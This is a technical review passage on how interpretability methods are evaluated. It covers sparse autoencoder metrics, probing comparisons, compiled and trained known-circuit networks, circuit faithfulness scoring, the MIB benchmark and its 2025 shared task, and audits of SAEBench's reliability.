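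Korznikov and colleagues also trained four SAE designs on artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 directions drawn from a known set of 3,200. When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its directions are wrong. In real models, TopK lost its advantage, and its frozen versions came about as close to the fully trained version as they did for the other designs.

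The paper presents this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs themselves. It recommends training the three restricted versions alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

### What beating a null model shows

If a method scores higher on a trained network than on random copies, the score depends on something that training produced. This does not show that the researcher's description is right. For example, a neuron that responds to male doctors would pass this test, but the labels "doctor" and "male" would fit it equally well. The comparison also does not show that the network uses the information.

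*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar and gives a small example of incomplete explanations that pass it. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B, so neither faithfulness nor a preference for small circuits can decide between them. Intervening on the full network shows that both are incomplete. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still carries the input, but the A-only circuit predicts an output of 0. The B-only circuit fails in the same way when B is set to 0. Only the account that includes both components predicts both results correctly.

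Failure to beat a null model is also easy to overinterpret. The information may be present even though the tested layers did not compute it, as with parts of speech in BERT.

### Simple methods on known concepts

A claim that a method is useful needs a tougher comparison than a random network, which nobody would use to detect harmful requests. The method should be compared with the tools people already have. Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison for SAE probes on their 113 datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. In what they call the "quiver of arrows" approach, they simulated a practitioner choosing among five standard methods, including ordinary linear probes, nearest-neighbour search and small neural networks. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and records its score on test data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the options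 and checked whether the test score rose.

With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was not very surprising, because an ordinary probe can find a good direction by itself when it has enough examples. An SAE's ready-made concepts should help more when data are scarce or imbalanced, so the team also tested training sets as small as two examples and classes as imbalanced as 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any setting.

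They also tested probes after flipping up to half of the training labels, and on texts that differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Validation data are unreliable in these conditions, so they compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. The SAE probe did worse on average in both conditions. Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, probing scores rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

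Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result on a safety task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. According to a set of notes on the post, the test prompts used new jailbreaks and the linear probes were nearly perfect. The team had expected a probe built on a few good SAE latents to be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. After this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

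These results carry some weight because the researchers who reported them had hoped for the opposite. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, their account of the 113-dataset study, says they "really wanted SAEs to win" and describes how they were misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they had worked hard enough on the baseline.

Still, the comparison is only an indirect test of whether SAEs find real concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even knowing a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. An ordinary linear probe can already use any direction in the model's activations.

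### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Supporters of SAEs can also reply that the main use of an SAE may be to reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. All 113 datasets came with labels, and losing to a probe on a known concept is little evidence of how well an SAE reveals unknown ones.

The same study contains some evidence for this reply. One of its datasets, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers examined a latent that responds to ungrammatical text and noticed that many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. They asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe trained on 128 latents, and that probe was considerably more accurate than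 an ordinary one. This is plausibly because both probes were trained on the wrong labels and the SAE was not.

The researchers nevertheless count this as a draw, because the ordinary probe also flagged many of the bad labels when they checked it. They judge the case of the full stops that identified ChatGPT's writing to be a draw too. When they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation, so it could also have exposed the problem.

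That seems to undervalue SAEs a little. In both cases the team found the problem by reading latents and only then checked whether a probe could have found it. Finding a problem with a probe is much easier when one knows what to look for. An SAE also splits a dataset's patterns into many latents, each with its own description, while a probe gives a single direction. A fair test of discovery would have two groups search the same unfamiliar dataset, one using an SAE and the other using only simple tools, and count the real problems each group found. The probing study did not include such a test, so it does not settle whether SAEs are better than simple tools for discovery.

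## Benchmarks for methods that find circuits

The A-only circuit showed that a circuit can beat a random network and still leave out half the mechanism. Scoring a circuit-finding method directly requires networks whose circuits are known. Researchers have built several collections of these, but the networks are small and artificial. Other benchmarks therefore use ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown, so the results depend much more on the metric.

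### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The programs are written in a language called RASP, which has two kinds of operation. One changes the value at each token separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. The other chooses which tokens each token reads from and averages a value over them, as an attention head does.

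The paper's main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it is not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input x a c x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler represents the program as a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each operation can produce. It translates each node into a hand-designed MLP block or attention head, then assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on. It then reserves separate entries of the activation vector for each variable and writes out the weight matrices. The compiled network for the x program has four layers. The first MLP layer computes the marks, the second attention layer averages them, and the remaining two layers do nothing.

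A tester can run a circuit-finding method on this network and compare the result with the true circuit. Most methods give each edge an importance score, so a natural measure is the AUROC for separating the true circuit's edges from the others.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own entries in the activation vector. A tool could therefore succeed by reading off single entries, which would not work in a real language model. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method might also fail on compiled networks but work on real models, because it relies on properties that only real models have.

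The team tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the activation vector into fewer entries. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8). It seems to have learned to store each token's target position as a single number, while the compiled network used a separate entry for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network's computation exactly enough to be an exact reference for checking explanations of it.

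### Training a network to keep a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a transformer and force it to keep a chosen circuit. They start with a compiled network and a larger, untrained transformer, and match each working component of the compiled network to a component of the transformer. They then train the transformer using a combination of three penalties.

The first penalty trains matched components to behave alike. While both networks process one input, the training program replaces the activations of a matched pair of components with the values they take on another input, and penalises the new network if the two outputs then differ. For the second penalty, the program makes the same kind of swap in a component of the new network that has no counterpart, and penalises the network if its output moves away from the correct answer. The third is an ordinary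 penalty for wrong answers when nothing has been swapped.

An earlier version of this training lacked the second penalty, so components outside the circuit could do part of the circuit's computation. Gupta and colleagues found that some did. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the required output every time on validation data. A component outside the circuit can still make a contribution that is the same for every input, which swapping activations between inputs does not reveal.

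Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of a published GPT-2 circuit for the name-completion task. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time from the output backwards, clearly beat a method that learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison of the two was much less clear. EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier, also did well, but plain edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly.

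The weights of these networks look much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's do. For 11 randomly chosen tasks, the team also disabled the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. The resulting changes in accuracy tracked those in normally trained networks more closely than the changes in Tracr's networks did.

But the normally trained networks in this comparison were also small, and each did a single task. Many researchers believe that large language models pack several features into overlapping directions. A network with only one task has too few features to need to do this, so a method could succeed on all 86 networks and still fail on a real language model.

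### What replaces the rest of the network

Nobody knows the true edges in an ordinary model, so researchers measure faithfulness, which requires disabling everything outside the proposed circuit. They can do this by setting activations to zero or by replacing them with either their average over many prompts or activations from a different prompt.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers disable the parts of the model outside the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They also retested the best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues (2023) had found in GPT-2 small for the name-completion task. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. They had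 described it as edges at particular tokens, but tested it by disabling whole components. When Miller and colleagues disabled edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they disabled edges or components at every token, and also when they replaced the disabled activations with activations from single prompts instead of averages.

A circuit's score can even depend on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores the right name higher than the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and by 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, because the circuit matched the model on average but not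 on many single prompts.

They also showed that the choice of ablation can change the answer key. Conmy and colleagues (2023) had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on the compiled network for the x program. Their answer key included an edge that carries token positions from the input to the attention head. This edge counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by setting it to zero, which destroys the positions, but not if its activation is replaced with one from another input, which changes nothing because the positions are the same in both inputs.

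The answer key was based on replacing activations with zeros, but the algorithms replaced them with activations from other inputs, and they failed to recover the full circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the algorithms and adapted two of them to work on edges. All three algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that how researchers disable parts of the model partly determines which question they are asking. Replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 expect a name at all. Replacing them with averages suits one who takes that expectation for granted and asks how the model picks the right name. This seems correct, but it doesn't justify all the variation in scores. The scores also changed with the number of prompts used to compute an average and with whether averaging came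 before or after dividing, and neither choice corresponds to a different question about the model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardizes these choices. It has two tracks. The circuit track tests methods that find the edges or components responsible for a task. The causal variable track tests methods that find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the digit to carry in an addition.

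Both tracks use four tasks: name completion, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about colours with the answer stated in the prompt, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part. The team chose the first two because researchers had studied them heavily, and the last two because researchers had not. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and a small network trained by the InterpBench method for name completion. The team does not test every model on every task, because looking for the mechanism of a skill makes little sense if the model lacks that skill. GPT-2 small, for instance, answers 3% of the science questions correctly.

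Each task has public training, validation and test data, and a private test set. Developers upload either edge scores or nine circuits that each contain between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges. The organisers evaluate these on the private set and post the results on a public leaderboard for each track. For name completion, the private prompts use names, objects and sentence templates that do not occur in the public data.

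Every prompt also comes with fixed *counterfactual* prompts, which are altered versions of it. To test a circuit, the evaluation program replaces all activations outside it with those from a counterfactual prompt. In the name task, the replacement prompt has a third name in place of the repeated one, so that neither name is the right answer. The metric m is the difference between two logits, one for the correct answer and one for the answer that the counterfactual prompt calls for. Faithfulness is then

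f = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-model score − empty-circuit score),

where the empty circuit is the model with everything replaced. If the circuit scores 3.3, the empty circuit 0.5 and the full model 4.0, then

f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

Subtracting the empty-circuit score means that a circuit earns no credit for a preference that remains when it is absent.

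### Two scores over all circuit sizes

A single value of f describes one circuit, and a larger circuit usually finds it easier to score well. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways. If k is the share of edges in the circuit,

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1.

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best.

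The scores differ because f can exceed 1. Some parts of a model push towards the wrong answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can do the task better than the full model. A circuit with f = 1.5 raises CPR, but it counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD. CPR is suited to finding what helps the model do the task, while CMD is suited to explaining what the model does, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues build different circuits for the two metrics. They keep the edges with the highest importance scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

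Both scores give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. The benchmark computes the areas with the trapezoid rule, which gives the circuit with half the edges a weight of 0.4 and the circuit with 1% of them a weight of less than 0.01. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 1% would score only about 0.014 worse on CMD. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods are therefore hard to interpret.

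### Which methods found the best circuits

The table gives public-test results for the name-completion task. In EAP, the replacement for an edge's activation can be a counterfactual activation, an average or a learned constant. One version of EAP-IG measures the slopes along a path between the two prompts' input embeddings, and the other along a path between their activations at each layer. Better methods have higher AUROC and lower CMD.

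| Method | Known-circuit network, AUROC | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned constant | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
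| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG-inputs had the best average CPR and CMD across all tasks and models. EAP-IG-activations, plain EAP with counterfactual activations, and the learned mask were competitive. Methods that select whole nodes did badly, probably because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors and makes no interventions, usually beat random scores by a wide margin but did worse than most of the attribution methods.

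Exact patching, which EAP approximates, was the best method on GPT-2 small and one of the worst on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its performance suffered because they could run it on only a small number of examples. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once.

The table gives mixed evidence on whether success on known circuits carries over to ordinary models. The rank correlation between the ten methods' results on the known-circuit network and on GPT-2 small is about zero, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between the known-circuit network and Qwen it is about 0.65, and between the two ordinary models it is only about 0.47. These figures are very rough with ten methods, they cover a single task, and AUROC and CMD measure different things.

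MIB's fixed rules make scores comparable, which addresses the main practical problem that Miller and colleagues raised. Fixing the rules doesn't make them the right ones, and Mueller and colleagues accept that the counterfactual prompt and the metric largely define the task. The rules also favour methods that use the same kind of replacement as the test. On GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD is 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages, a gap that Mueller and colleagues say they expected for this reason. On the known-circuit network, where circuits are scored against a list of edges, averages did slightly better. Rescoring the submitted circuits with other replacements would show how much the ranking depends on the rules.

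### SAE features against plain neurons

The causal variable track starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might store a 1 to carry because 7 + 5 is more than 9. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. Submitters specify which features of which activation hold the carry. The evaluation program swaps those features between the two prompts and checks whether the model also outputs 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps on which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

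One of the methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions in the activations to maximise this score. Others learn only which existing features to swap. These can be an SAE's latents, principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) or individual neurons.

DAS generally did best. For example, one variable in the colour questions is the position of the right answer in the list. For this variable in Gemma, DAS scored an average of 77 across layers, compared with 63 for neurons, 51 for SAE latents and 44 for swapping the whole activation.

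SAE latents were no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues report 16 direct comparisons, including some on RAVEL, an additional dataset about the country, continent and language of cities. Averaged over layers, neurons scored higher in all 16, by 1 to 14 points. When each method used its best layer, SAE latents led in three, by one point each. Mueller and colleagues add on the benchmark's website that SAE results sometimes approached those of the best methods and sometimes those of the worst.

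This fits the earlier finding that SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones, and the same reply applies, since the track tests only variables that somebody has already thought of. The test may also put SAEs at a slight disadvantage. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the evaluation keeps the reconstruction error from the original prompt. If that error contains part of the variable, swapping latents can't change that part.

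Low scores in this track can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. No method did better than chance at finding the carry in Gemma, and the best average in Llama was 54. Mueller and colleagues think these models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a form that none of the methods can isolate.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams submitted ten methods, eight of them for finding circuits.

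Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores. The table gives the average CPR over the three model-task pairs they tested: name completion in GPT-2 small, name completion in Qwen, and colour questions in Qwen.

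| Method | Public test set | Private test set |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| Sequential ensemble | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| Parallel ensemble | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 1.76 | 1.83 |

The hybrid kept its lead of about 0.2 on private data. The parallel ensemble lost its smaller lead because its CPR on the colour questions fell from 0.99 to 0.79, but the private set of colour questions has only 50 items, so the fall could easily be chance. On CMD, the hybrid tied with the baseline at 0.03.

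The size of the hybrid's gain is also uncertain. For the colour questions, Mondorf and colleagues give the baseline a private CPR of 1.15, while Mueller and colleagues list 1.61. Using the higher figure reduces the hybrid's average lead from 0.24 to 0.09. The lower figure is probably right, because it is close to the public score of 1.16, whereas 1.61 is close to the public score in the next column of the table, 1.64.

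Nikankin and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose edges once they have been scored. They resampled the training data and dropped edges whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful, which is a sensible response to the instability of circuit estimates described earlier. They also fixed the proportion of helpful edges and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimisation program. Arad and colleagues list this team's private-set scores beside baseline scores that match MIB's public results. Against MIB's private baselines, CPR for name completion rose from 2.04 to 2.39 in Llama and did not change in GPT-2 small. CMD for colour questions in Llama worsened from 0.14 to 0.45.

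Brunello and colleagues (2025) scored whole paths from input to output. On name completion, their method's CPR was 2.24 in GPT-2 small, above the private baseline of 1.89, but only 0.35 in Qwen, where the baseline was 1.73. Anyone who tested the method only on GPT-2 small would have reported a clear success.

The competing teams were not all independent of the benchmark or of each other. Nikankin's group of seven includes four of MIB's creators, two of whom also organised the shared task. There is no evidence that they used the private data, but MIB is not an external benchmark for them. Most members of the team in the causal variable track, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), were also on Mondorf's team.

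Results on the private sets matched most of the original MIB results too, usually to within a few hundredths, except on the hard science questions. In Llama, the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private one, close to the 0.25 for random scores, and three other EAP methods fell similarly. The CMD of these methods barely changed on the same private questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. The cause may be an error in evaluating or reporting the CPR scores.

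In the causal variable track, Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear steps to the training of DAS. On the RAVEL city data in Llama, the average score rose from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. On the carry, it fell from 54 to 53. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, including ones that the model doesn't have. A large probe that memorises random labels has the same problem. A private test set does little to prevent this, because a method that computes the variable on its own can also do so on new prompts.

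## Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders and steering

MIB tests how well an SAE isolates a variable specified in advance. SAE designers also need to know whether a new design is better than the last one. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, they rely on proxy scores for quality. Other researchers choose which designs to adopt based on small gains in these scores, so unreliable scores could lead them to choose worse designs.

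### What SAEBench measures

Most designers have judged SAEs by sparsity and fidelity. Sparsity is usually given as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Fidelity is how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. One way to measure it is to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model carry on, and record its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Then

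loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss),

where "with zeros" means that the activations are all set to zero. If the three losses are 10.5 with zeros, 2.9 with the reconstruction and 2.5 normally, the SAE recovers 7.6/8.0, or 95%.

Activating more latents per input makes reconstruction easier, so designers compare fidelity at equal sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAEBench* that this comparison is not enough. In theory, an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with one latent active at a time, but explain nothing.

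SAEBench therefore scores SAEs on eight metrics. Four have already come up: loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing (classifying texts with only the best few latents) and RAVEL, the causal editing test that tries to move Paris to Japan. The other four are:

- *Feature absorption* looks for gaps that sparsity encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can save a latent by activating only "pig" on pigs and leaving "mammal" silent. The metric looks for similar gaps in latents for the first letter of a word.
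- *Unlearning* tests whether forcing certain latents to negative values makes a model forget biology without forgetting other subjects.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example texts in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The tester sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and tries the probe on balanced texts. If the biased probe scores 60% there, a probe trained on balanced data scores 90%, and the deletion raises the biased probe to 75%, SCR is 0.5, because the deletion closed half the gap.
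- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. The tester zeroes the N latents that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the others.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested groups of latents so that the first few thousand can reconstruct the activations without the rest. This encourages the early latents to stand for general concepts. At low L0, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven on loss recovered, so a designer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. But over the usual range of sparsity, they ranked first on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

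Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 also had mixed effects. It generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design, but it worsened absorption and lowered SCR in most designs other than Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably predict performance on other tasks, and they chose not to combine the eight metrics into a single score. They also found that Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because small models represent concepts such as professions weakly.

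This conclusion is only as good as the metrics behind it. The team invented two of them, SCR and TPP, for this benchmark.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench's versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. It also audits *sae-probes*, a later addition that does sparse probing on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five. Chanin co-authored SAEBench and helped write its absorption metric, which the audit leaves out because that metric diagnoses one specific fault.

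Chanin's simplest test was to score one SAE repeatedly. Most of these metrics have random steps, such as choosing which latents to describe or training a probe. Fixing the random seed makes a score repeatable but doesn't show how much the score would change with another seed. Chanin ran each metric with five seeds on an SAE with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Because the SAE stayed the same, all the variation in the table is noise in the metrics. The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that a reader should trust if each was scored once.

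| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
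| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column comes from a standard calculation. If a metric's scores have standard deviation σ across seeds, the difference between two independent scores has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², and so a standard deviation of σ√2. If we knew σ exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ only 5% of the time. But Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs, and it could be too low. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

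minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

RAVEL's cause score, which measures how often an edit changes the intended fact, has s = 0.019, so the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.019 ≈ 0.075. If a new SAE raises the cause score from 0.68 to 0.73, with one run for each SAE, the gain of 0.05 is too small to show that the new SAE is better. The gain would still be too small if 0.019 were exactly right, because the threshold would then be 0.053.

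The designer can fix this by running each SAE several times and comparing averages. With three runs each, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s, or 0.043, and the gain of 0.05 would pass. With five runs it gives about 1.5s. (Chanin puts these multipliers at 1.6 and 1.0, but they do not follow from his formula.)

The thresholds don't carry over well to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on three more, including one each for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that the standard deviations vary by up to about a factor of two. His tables show more variation. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviations range from 0.007 to 0.060. On a smaller Gemma SAE, the cause score's standard deviation was only 0.008, which gives a threshold of 0.031, so a single-run gain of 0.05 would have exceeded it. Designers should compute the threshold for their own SAEs. To claim that one design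 is better, they also need to train each design more than once, since rescoring an SAE doesn't measure how much retraining would change its score.

SAEBench defines RAVEL's combined score as the average of the cause score and the isolation score, which measures how well an edit leaves other facts unchanged. In Chanin's runs, the cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but the combined score's was 0.001. Seeds that raised one score must have lowered the other by almost the same amount. A higher cause score may therefore reflect more aggressive editing rather than a better SAE.

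TPP was the noisiest metric. At 20 latents, the setting Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results, its mean was 0.045 and its standard deviation was 0.016. The minimum reliable difference is therefore 0.063, which is larger than the mean.

### SAEs with known answers

A metric can be stable across seeds without measuring quality, as the number of latents in an SAE is. To test whether the metrics track quality, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which he and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built in 2026. Its artificial activations, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, are sparse sums of known directions. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 of these directions, one for each feature, and some features are much more common than others. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. This imitates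 the way that "dog" and "cat" both imply "animal" but rarely describe the same thing.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, which he assumed would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. To measure true quality, he paired each latent's direction with a different true direction and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. He then built artificial versions of the SAEBench tasks, such as using a few latents to predict whether feature 1,347 is active. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and true quality, which should be close to 1 for a good metric.

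| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but it could not distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

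TPP with 10 latents had no relation to SAE quality. When Chanin used rare features that the SAEs were not expected to learn, TPP correlated with quality (0.42), although a sound metric should show no relation in that case.

Chanin tested SCR with an oracle SAE, whose directions are the true ones and whose latents always have exactly the right values. With 10 latents deleted, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deleted, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. This may be because a good SAE needs only a few latents for the unwanted concept, so deleting many also removes information that the probe needs.

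The evidence against SCR with 10 latents is otherwise mixed, since its correlation of 0.65 is close to those of sparse probing. Chanin also tried three variants of the artificial data, on which this correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 among trained SAEs. He treats the range as a serious failure, but he trained only five SAEs per variant. Rank correlations between unrelated lists of five have a standard deviation of 0.5, so −0.10 is weak evidence either way. TPP did better on these variants than on the original data, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.77, but these include the oracle and some deliberately damaged SAEs, which are easy to rank.

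Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither could be part of this test. Chanin did check them on a real Gemma SAE that he damaged by shuffling the decoder, so that each latent got another latent's direction. RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, as they should. But the scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because they depend only on when each latent is active. An SAE could therefore get excellent scores on all three and be useless for steering.

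### Following the scores through training

For his last test, Chanin scored SAEs at many points during training. He expected a good metric to rise as an SAE learns, and to vary more between different SAEs than between consecutive checkpoints of the same SAE.

He began with four clearly different SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, two Matryoshka and two BatchTopK (a design that keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens). TPP with 50 or more latents deleted fell during training on all four. SCR with 10 latents fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, so someone using it on a standard design could conclude that training was making the SAE worse.

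Chanin also divided the spread between the four SAEs by the fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 1.8 for automated interpretability and 1.0 for RAVEL's cause score. When the ratio is near 1, a single checkpoint is weak evidence of which SAE is better.

Designers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in a single setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants by more than chance would explain. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's combined score. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. If the winners were random, this would happen three times in eight. The average rank correlation between metrics was also lower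 on these similar SAEs, at 0.08 compared with 0.44 on the four dissimilar ones.

These results show that most of the metrics can't guide small design choices, but not that the metrics are wrong. Nobody knows whether the four variants differ in quality, and if they don't, a correct metric would not rank one above the others.

### Whether to drop SCR and TPP

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong because every setting has a problem. Deleting few latents gives a score that usually rises during training but is mostly noise. Deleting many gives a steadier score, but it falls as the SAE trains.

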